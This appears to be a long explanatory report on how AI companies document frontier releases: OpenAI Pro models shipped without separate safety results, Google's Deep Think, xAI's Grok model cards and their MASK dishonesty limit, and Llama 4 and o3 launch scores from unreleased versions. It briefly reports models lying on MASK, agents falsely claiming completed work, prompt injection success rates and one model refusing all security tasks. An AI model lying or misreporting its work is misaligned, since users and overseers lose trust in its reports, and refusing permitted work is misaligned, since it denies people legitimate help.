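*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how two outside researchers noticed the gap by accident ("SOTA" means state of the art). While working on a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, they meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of skills used in biology research, but ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead. The run cost $6,000, and the scores were noticeably higher. On Fig-QA, the part of LAB-Bench about scientific figures, GPT-5.2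 Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. The researchers looked for safety-relevant results from OpenAI to check this against and found none.

They then found the same gap for GPT-5.4 Pro, which they called probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They based that judgment on a comparison across the few benchmarks that all three leading companies had reported.

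| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

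The table supports a claim that GPT-5.4 Pro was at or near the top in general reasoning and web search, although according to a footnote to the post, the companies' harnesses differed in the rows where models used tools. None of the five benchmarks measures laboratory biology or cyberattacks, so the claim about dangerous tasks is an extrapolation. The researchers thought the model was highly unlikely to pose catastrophic risks, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests would apply to it too.

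Readers soon pointed out that OpenAI had explained its reasoning for o3-pro and GPT-5, and that others had already complained about it. Mahajan and the co-author added a prominent correction. They now thought Pro was probably scaffolding (software that organises several runs of the Thinking model) and accepted that "SOTA system" might be a better term than "SOTA model". They also acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested Pro privately, but would bet significant money that it had tested Pro less thoroughly than Thinking.

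They still kept their recommendations. OpenAI charges much more for Pro, lists it as a separate model for developers and presents it separately at launch, so the company evidently regards Pro as more capable. Outsiders also cannot verify when a Pro model is close enough to a threshold to need its own tests. The post proposes that a team of one to three people run a standard set of safety tests whenever a major model is released without a substantive model card. The main obstacle is the cost of running the models, as the $6,000 mistake suggests.

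Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had raised the underlying objection when o3-pro came out. He argued that developers call the document a system card because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He said that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be much the same, it should say so. Mowshowitz went further, asking to see o3-pro's results on the charts and later arguing that OpenAI should have used GPT-5 Pro for every safety framework test not run under time pressure. OpenAI's explanation in the GPT-5 card is the kind of candour Brundage asked for, but it doesn't provide the results Mowshowitz wanted.

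### What separate Pro tests found

Seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 launch, OpenAI refined its position in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It still "generally" treats the base model's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. It published some results from these separate tests, so readers can check how good the proxies are.

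On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The Pro setting therefore raised the score about five times as much as the new model did. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if the score jumped by 30%, which it seems to read as 30 percentage points. GPT-5.5 Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was 8.29 points, well below that threshold. As a proportion of the older score, the gain was 27%, much closer to 30%.

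Another test covers the practical knowledge and troubleshooting skills that someone trying to make biological weapons might lack. GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% once OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI later said the test has 60 questions, so Pro beat the baseline by one question, which could easily be chance. The result also had no practical effect, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. But a reader who had only the base model's result would have wrongly placed Pro below the baseline.

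For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could break into widely used, well-protected software. It gave the model large amounts of test-time compute and checked its progress automatically. This is close to the favourable case in the worked example, with many attempts and a way to recognise success. The model still produced no working critical-severity exploit against the software in its standard configuration.

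More computation doesn't always help much. *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, a July 2026 paper, tested GPT-5.5 at six settings on questions about office documents. The highest Pro setting scored 63.09%, 3.98 points more than the lightest Thinking setting, but its responses took about 6.8 times as long. The confidence intervals for the highest Pro setting and the heaviest Thinking setting overlap. The size of the Pro advantage depends on the task, so it can't be inferred from the base model's score.

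The most recent case is GPT-6 Astra Pro. OpenAI offered it on some of its more expensive plans when it launched Astra in September 2026, but the launch tables have no scores for Astra Pro. The biology section of OpenAI's system card has no separate results for it either, and the change log doesn't mention any later addition.

In cybersecurity, this could not affect the classification, because Astra already meets the Critical threshold, the highest in OpenAI's framework. In biology, Astra is rated High, one level below Critical. OpenAI tested for Critical with four prediction tasks, each with a provisional threshold. Astra came closest on a task about engineered virus shells, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. It would need a 14% gain to reach the threshold, and GPT-5.5 Pro gained 21% over its base model on the biochemistry tests. Extra computation may affect the two measures quite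 differently, and crossing one threshold would not settle the classification, but the margin is narrow enough that a Pro result would be useful.

| Pro model | Released | OpenAI's card for that generation | Published safety results for Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | o3, April 16, 2025 | None in the card, which is older than o3-pro |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 7, 2025 | GPT-5, same day | Biology |
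| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant and Thinking | None found by Mahajan and the co-author |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, same day | None found by Mahajan and the co-author |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | Some biology tests |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | None in the launch tables or the card's biology section |

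Outside testers have also concentrated on the base models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5 Thinking and two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and its findings in the models' cards include no separate results for the Pro versions.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think: relying on an earlier model's tests

Deep Think is Google's mode for extended reasoning. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In 2025, Google had published a separate model card for an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for the February version.

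Gallagher recounts the exchange for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run extra safety tests and that these showed the model was safe to release, but Google gave no results.

Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The passage Gallagher quotes is about testing, not publishing, so the second reply may satisfy it. The first reply is harder to defend because a near-tripling of the ARC-AGI-2 score seems material, even though the benchmark consists of abstract puzzles and reveals little about weapons or hacking.

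Google's own reasoning about safety margins also weakens the first reply, because that reasoning holds only if the earlier model stayed below the alert thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so its results in that area could not be used to show that a more capable successor was safe.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model, and that for seven days users apparently had an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The scores fit this inference. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, so Deep Think would have had to add only 7.5 points, compared with 53.5 if it ran on Gemini 3 Pro. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Google's first reply contradicts the inference. The truth could also be less clear-cut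 than either account, because Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3.1 Pro in its card as "based on Gemini 3 Pro".

The card does contain the evidence that the Midas Project had asked for, at least for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google ran a full set of dangerous-capability tests "focusing on Deep Think mode" and labelled the results by mode. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 with Deep Think. In one task, the model cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half that of the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model did not reach any critical capability level.

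Google tested Gemini's cybersecurity capabilities with and without Deep Think. Deep Think did considerably worse when Google accounted for the cost of computation, and it showed no sign of greater capability even with a lot of computation. This result is a useful corrective to calculations based on repeated attempts. For this model and this risk, the standard mode would have been a good proxy for the extended one, but Google had to test both to establish that.

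If Gallagher's inference is right, Google documented the updated Deep Think seven days after releasing it, and the tests found nothing that should have stopped the release. If it is wrong, Google never published separate results for the February 12 version. Google dates the tests only to February 2026, so it may have run them before or after the update. It is unclear whether the Gemini 4 models' extended-reasoning modes have separate results.

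### When a change needs new tests

OpenAI usually publishes new documentation when the trained model changes, even if the name stays the same. In August 2026, it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding tools. It published a new system card for the update and distinguished the two versions by month. It has usually not published a new card when only the amount of computation changed.

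This rule is easy for a company to apply, because it knows whether it has changed the model's parameters. Outsiders can't check, as the argument over Deep Think shows, and the rule misses gains that come from the system around the model. The alternative, as Google's framework is worded, is to retest whenever capability rises materially. That is more closely tied to risk, but a company has to run some tests to find out whether it needs to run the rest. California's SB 53 requires a report for a substantially modified model, which leaves room for the same disagreement.

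OpenAI's approach to GPT-5.5 Pro is a sensible compromise. The company stated what the base results were meant to cover and reran some of the tests where extra computation could change the conclusion. OpenAI also doesn't limit its system cards to new models. On September 29, 2026, it added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the unchanged Astra model. Agents that act continuously raise risks that a slower chatbot such as GPT-5.5 Pro doesn't, so the two products need not have equally long write-ups.

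A company's own advertising would also be a practical trigger for new tests. OpenAI published higher benchmark scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, and Google did the same for Deep Think, so both had measured a difference in capability and thought it large enough to promote. Each could have published safety results for the same setting. Astra Pro is a harder case under this rule, because OpenAI sells it as a premium option but published no scores for it in the launch tables.

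## Grok 4 to Grok 4.6: launches with benchmark scores first and model cards later

When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it had not published safety testing for any version of Grok. OpenAI and Google could point to another model's tests when critics asked about GPT-4.1 and Deep Think, but xAI had none to point to. It has since released a series of model cards, and the delay between launch and card has become much shorter. The company now belongs to SpaceX and calls itself SpaceXAI.

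| Model | First public access | First card | Documentation lag | Outside testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days | Not established |
| Grok 4.20 | By April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Not established | Safety tests of an early version by unnamed testers |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | 6 days | Capability benchmarks only |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | None, going by the card's date | Capability, cybersecurity and biology |
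| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | Date not established | Not established | A score on an outside firm's biosafety benchmark |

### Grok 4: six weeks without a card

Musk presented Grok 4 on the night of July 9, 2025. He called it "the smartest AI in the world" and said it could get perfect SAT scores, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI had not disclosed the model's training methods or datasets and had not yet published a model card.

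Researchers at rival companies soon objected. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about a model card. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders could not judge the tests.

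xAI had not joined the White House pledge, but it had signed the Seoul commitments. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lack of a deadline makes it hard to call a late card a breach.

Meanwhile, two problems with Grok 4 had become public. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme in which an earlier version had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. xAI explained both problems and changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives it. xAI may not have known about either problem before release, so even a model card published at launch might not have mentioned them.

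xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt included xAI's refusal policy. xAI had changed its prompts between the launch and the card's publication, so the refusal results may not describe the system that people were using in July.

Grok 4 also scored well in at least one sensitive area. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI lists Grok 4's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory protocols, as 55%, compared with a human baseline of 22%. Marks was asking about this kind of result, although a high score on such a test does not show that a model can help someone build a weapon.

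### The limit on dishonest answers

In August 2025, xAI also published a safety framework with an unusually concrete rule that a model's rate of dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark should stay below 50%. MASK measures lying separately from ignorance. The tester records the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks about the same matter in a neutral setting to find out what the model "believes". An answer counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer contradicts them. Grok 4 scored 43%, so xAI's main model already met the limit.

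xAI's next model, Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap model for programming, scored 71.9% and did not meet the limit. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, considered this a violation, and The Information reported it that autumn. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of violating the limit and "trying to do so quietly".

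xAI had a reasonable point about the test, since programmers rarely put a coding assistant under the kind of social pressure that MASK applies. But in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledges that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". Honesty also matters in coding, because an agent can report that it fixed a bug when it didn't. xAI later built a benchmark for exactly this. If the company thought coding models needed a different limit, it should have written that into the framework before releasing one. At least it published the score, without which nobody outside could have raised the matter.

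xAI followed with the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17. It evaluated Grok 4.1 both with and without extended reasoning, which OpenAI has often not done for its Pro models.

The MASK results then fell sharply. Grok 4.20 scored 27% in April 2026, and Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% in July. Most of the second drop may come from a change in grading. For Grok 4.5, the company used "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, but the company gave no score under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from the change in grading. The old limit would also be very loose under the new grading, because a model could score 70 times as high as Grok 4.5 and still pass. SpaceXAI now describes the result as "a release indicator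 rather than a pass/fail result".

### What the Grok 4.5 card is for

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, with a chart showing it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", but faster and cheaper. A day later, *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai, noted that xAI had published model cards for Grok 4 and 4.1 but "nothing for 4.5 yet".

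SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days after the launch. Its stated "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities so that readers know where it is most useful. Three months earlier, xAI had described the Grok 4.20 card as an assessment of that model's safety. The Grok 4.5 card also covers safety, but only after about ten pages of results on coding, office work, AI research and search.

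SpaceXAI's report of Grok 4.5's benchmark results serves its purpose fairly well. The company says it tested the final deployed version unless otherwise stated, lists the reasoning effort for each model, and includes many benchmarks on which Grok loses. Grok 4.5 beats Opus 4.8 on seven of the ten results in the coding section, one of them by only 0.1 points, so "Opus-class" was a fair description.

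The scores come from several sources. The table uses the July 20 revision of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which identifies more of the testers than the earlier version.

| Who ran Grok 4.5 | Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis | DeepSWE 1.0 (software engineering) | 62.0% | 55.8% |
| Artificial Analysis | GDPval-AA v2 (professional documents) | 1535 | 1600 |
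| Artificial Analysis | τ³-banking (customer service with tools) | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| Datacurve, DeepSWE's maker | DeepSWE 1.1 | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| Mercor, APEX-SWE's maker | APEX-SWE (integration and diagnosis) | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| Cursor | SWE-Bench Multilingual (repairs in several languages) | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| SpaceXAI | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| SpaceXAI | FalseClaimBench (honest reports of completed work) | 84.0% | 59.0% |

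Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, should not count as an outside tester. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, partly on anonymised data from its own users, and SpaceX was buying it for $60 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*. However, its result does not seem biased in Grok's favour, since it puts Grok behind Opus 4.8. Grok is ahead in three of the five results from outside testers.

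The largest lead in the table, 25 points, is on FalseClaimBench, an internal SpaceXAI test that outsiders can't rerun. That lead may well be real, but a customer choosing between the two models should give more weight to the smaller leads that someone else measured.

### Same model, different harness

Grok 4.5's two DeepSWE results show how much a comparison can change with the test conditions. Artificial Analysis ran DeepSWE 1.0 with each company's own harness, while Datacurve ran DeepSWE 1.1 with mini-swe-agent for every model.

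| Model | DeepSWE 1.0, own harnesses | DeepSWE 1.1, common harness | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1% | 70.0% | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 67.0% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 59.0% | +3.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | 53.0% | −9.0 |

Grok 4.5 goes from six points ahead of Opus 4.8 to six points behind. The benchmark version and the harness changed together, so we can't tell from the table which was responsible. But if version 1.1 were simply harder, the other models' scores should have fallen too. More likely, Grok 4.5 works much better in the harness its maker designed for it, though the new version's tasks or grading may also have suited it less.

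Both results are useful, as are Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. The first matters more to a programmer using Grok in SpaceXAI's own tool, Grok Build, and the second to a company planning to build the model into its own software. SpaceXAI published both, although the second was unflattering, and used version 1.1 in its launch table for the next model.

The reversal was bigger on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming projects. In the July card, Grok 4.5 led with 29.0%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 26.0% and Fable 5 at 24.0%, and SpaceXAI called it "exceptionally capable" at such work. A month later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported results for version 1.1 from the benchmark's maker, Abundant AI. Grok 4.5 scored 29.4%, almost the same as before, but Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% and Fable 5 45.0%. Grok 4.5 was now last of eight models. In the new runs, each rival model was run in its own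 company's harness. SpaceXAI does not name the rivals' harness in the July card, so readers can't tell whether a poor harness had held them back or the benchmark had changed.

### When a refusal counts as zero

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The July 14 card lists Grok 4.5 at 80.4%, GPT-5.5 at 73.7% and Opus 4.8 at 0.0%. According to a footnote, Anthropic's models refused every task, so SpaceXAI entered a zero.

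SpaceXAI described the test as "a pure measure of ability" and ran Grok 4.5 without its usual safeguards. Opus 4.8 evidently still had its safeguards, so its score of zero suggests that it might refuse this kind of security work, but badly understates its ability. In the revision six days later, SpaceXAI took rivals' scores from their own system cards, using results without safeguards where it could. Opus 4.8's score rose to 78.1%, which cut Grok 4.5's lead over it from 80 points to 2.3. SpaceXAI also added two models that scored higher, and Grok 4.5 fell from first place to third.

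The ranking changed again in August, when the Grok 4.6 card listed Grok 4.5 at 79.0% and GPT-5.5 at 81.8% instead of 73.7%. Those figures put Grok 4.5 behind GPT-5.5 as well.

SpaceXAI used HackerBench, an internal set of hacking tasks, to test behaviour with safeguards on. Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.8 and 25.0% for GPT-5.5. Neither Grok 4.5 nor Opus 4.8 refused any of the harmless requests, although Opus 4.8 had refused everything on CyberGym. The two tests must differ in what they count as harmful work, which is a good reason not to rank companies' safeguards by a test that one of them wrote.

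### Biology and refusals

Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the human baseline. Grok 4.20 had scored 54%. Grok 4.5 also scored 90.9% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, and 87.0% on a test of finding the most important mistake in a laboratory protocol. SpaceXAI concludes that the model's knowledge is "solid but sub-threshold" and would give limited help to someone already trained.

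The card does not state the threshold. It also omits the human baselines that xAI published with its Grok 4.20 results, so a newcomer could not know that 65.5% is a very high score. The conclusion may be right, since doing well on multiple-choice questions and troubleshooting exercises is very different from making a weapon. But Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's biology threshold applies even more strongly here.

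The refusal results are better than the biology evidence. With all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biological requests and 96.7% of chemical ones. It complied with 1.1% of harmful requests across six languages, and 0.73% when testers used jailbreaks. SpaceXAI says little about how hard those jailbreaks were, so the 0.73% figure is hard to compare with other companies' results.

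The Grok 4.5 card omits some tests that were in the Grok 4.20 card. Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the explicitly malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and prompt injections succeeded against it 33% of the time in another test, AgentDojo. xAI also audited it for sabotage. SpaceXAI promotes Grok 4.5 as "highly agentic", but its card has no results for AgentHarm, AgentDojo or sabotage. HackerBench partly overlaps with these tests, but only for cyberattacks. The card also mentions no outside safety testers, whereas xAI gave unnamed evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test for harmful compliance and deception. These are probably the card's most serious gaps for a buyer who wants an agent to read email or browse the web.

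### The revision of July 20

SpaceXAI's revised card adds sections on electrical engineering, 3D modelling and computer-aided design. Several tables now include GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released widely the day after Grok 4.5. The card has a revision date but no list of changes, so readers have to compare the two versions line by line.

Some corrections hurt Grok, as on CyberGym, and others helped it. Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, which cut its lead over Grok 4.5 from 14.3 points to 3.6. SpaceXAI first credited a 44.0% score on DeepSWE 1.1 to its own older model, Grok 4.3, but now credits it to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. GPT-5.5, which had come second on FalseClaimBench, disappeared from that table without explanation.

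The revision also introduced an apparent error. On DeepSearchQA, a test of multi-step web research, the first version listed Grok 4.5 at 85.3% and Opus 4.8 at 84.8%. The revision lists them at 38.4% and 40.7%, the same as their scores on RelBench, a test of machine learning on databases. Someone probably pasted the wrong row, since the original figures return in the August card.

A change in the biology section is more important. In the first version, SpaceXAI said it had run the WMDP tests with safeguards on. In the revision, it says it ran the biology and chemistry benchmarks without safeguards unless it states otherwise, but the scores are identical. One of the descriptions is probably wrong. If the first was correct, refusals could have lowered the scores, so the results may understate what the model knows.

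### Grok 4.6: a card dated launch day

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.6 on August 12, 2026, and dated its model card the same day. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) has a table of ten benchmarks and three short paragraphs on safety but doesn't mention the card, which may be why some press reports said there was none. The card's date is self-reported and doesn't show the hour it went online, but SpaceXAI issued a revision on August 17, so the card came out at most five days after the launch and probably on the same day.

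The Grok 4.6 card improves on its predecessor by comparing the new model with Grok 4.5 on nearly every safety test, naming 14 firms that ran or shared benchmarks, and including a change log. SpaceXAI also gave outside testers a version without restrictions and reports that they corroborated its cybersecurity findings, but it does not name them or publish their results. In a separate post, SpaceXAI describes biology tests by an outside firm, LatchBio, in which Grok 4.6 often detected that the files in its working environment did not match the stated purpose of a request, and then refused.

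The results are mixed compared with Grok 4.5. Compliance under standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The dishonesty rate on MASK-Rectified rose from 0.67% to 1.90%, and the rate of invented facts rose from 0.98% to 1.7%. The rates are small, and some of the differences could be noise. Still, a reader of the announcement would have learned only that SpaceXAI had "improved and calibrated" the safeguards.

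In biology, the company again reports that the model is below its thresholds without giving the numbers in the card, this time referring readers to its safety framework. xAI (2025) issued a version of that framework on December 31 that also discusses public transparency and third-party review. The change log records corrections to the HackerBench, self-harm and MASK results but not the original values, so readers can't tell whether the first version made the model look better than it should have.

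### Grok 4.7

Grok 4.7 followed on September 21, 2026, with a larger base model and what SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) calls "an entirely new safeguard stack". Results for Grok 4.6 may no longer apply after these changes, so a separate model card is more important. One does exist, as Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers to an "official model card" with benchmarks and safeguard evaluations, but the post gives no date for it.

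The announcement contains two safety scores. Grok 4.7 came first on LatchBio's biosafety benchmark with 62.4%, and it let through 3.3% of risky requests on HackerBench. The HackerBench figure isn't directly comparable with Grok 4.6's 6.9%, because SpaceXAI had moved from version 0.2 of the benchmark to version 0.3.

The capability claims also need care. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Grok 4.7 cost less per task on CursorBench 4.0 than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 at their most expensive settings. But Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% to Grok 4.7's 46.3%, and the benchmark belongs to Cursor, SpaceXAI's partner. The main table compares Grok 4.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol and leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. Astra appears only in separate charts, including one for the chip-design benchmark EEBench, where Deutscher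 noted that it beat Grok 4.7.

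## Llama 4 and o3: launch scores from versions that were not released

Meta and OpenAI have each announced a model with a headline score from a version the public never received. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited second place on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, but a specially tuned variant had earned that place. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a record 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, later tested the released o3 and got about 10%.

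Both models had cards, so the problem here was not a missing document.

| | Llama 4 Maverick | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline score announced | April 5–6, 2025 | December 20, 2024 |
| First public access | April 5–6, 2025 | April 16, 2025 |
| First card | Model card for the downloadable model, date not established | System card, April 16, 2025 |
| Documentation lag | Not established | None |
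| Outside capability tests before release | Arena users, on unreleased variants | ARC Prize, on an earlier version |
| Outside capability tests after release | Arena, Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI |

Documentation lag does not capture the whole problem with o3, because the FrontierMath score had already been public for 117 days when OpenAI released the model and its card.

### How votes become a rating

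Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was called LMArena when Llama 4 came out. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By May 2025, LMArena had collected more than three million votes.

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players who have not all met each other. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain the method as part of an audit of the leaderboard. Each model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ*, and it beats model *j* with probability

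π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

Arena finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes and converts them to points on a scale like the one used in chess. On that scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 20-point lead means about 53%, which few users would notice.

The rating measures which answers people prefer. A voter may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it is long, friendly and neatly laid out, and the rating counts both votes equally.

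### The experimental Maverick

In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta credited a rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. A careful reader could tell that the score might not belong to the ordinary model. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta did not mention that the result did not apply to the downloadable version. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Nathan Lambert called the results "fake" and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its headline score.

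Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere. Arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of Maverick's head-to-head comparisons. These showed that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The operators also added the downloadable model to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on April 12.

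Arena's style control setting adjusts ratings for features such as length and formatting. The experimental version fell only from second to fifth when the setting was on, so those features probably explain a small part of the difference between the two versions of Maverick. The rest could come from better content or from aspects of style the setting does not adjust for, such as tone.

Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added that Meta's reading of their policy was not what they expected from developers, and promised to tighten it. In Meta's defence, Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many variants.

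Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on benchmark test sets. He blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly. This explanation is plausible for some of the early complaints, since many companies can host an open-weight model, each with different software. It does not explain the gap between the two Mavericks on Arena, because they were different models.

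A rank of 32nd also made the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder cautioned that score differences on Arena were often marginal, and that widely used Claude models ranked below the older Qwen 2.5. Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks (*Llama 4 Maverick*). Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its own index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's latest V3 model at 53.

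Artificial Analysis had to correct its independent scores because it had been marking some multiple-choice answers wrong when the models wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. After the fix, Maverick's score rose by one point, and the smaller Scout model's rose from 36 to 43.

Meta's model card was better evidence about Maverick than the leaderboard claim because it covered the models that people could download. It lists scores such as 69.8% on the GPQA Diamond science test and specifies how many worked examples each prompt contained. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public documents, advises readers to consider these tables separately from the announcement's marketing claims. Meta produced the results itself, but anyone with enough hardware can rerun the tests.

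Outsiders quickly checked another of Meta's claims. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (units of text, typically a few characters long) and Maverick 1 million. Fiction.live tested how well models follow complicated stories. At 120,000 tokens, Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly, Scout 15.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. The results show that Meta's limits were a poor guide to usefulness, but not that they were false, since a model can accept a long text and still understand it poorly.

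### Twenty-seven private variants

Singh and colleagues published their audit at the end of the same month. They combined data from about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and then decide which to release. To count these private variants, the researchers collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' responses about their identity. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all from March, just before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 to Google. They attributed another 16 to Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

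A developer can therefore test many variants and publish only the best result. The researchers argued that this breaks the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that a rating is an unbiased estimate, not the highest of several. They recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three.

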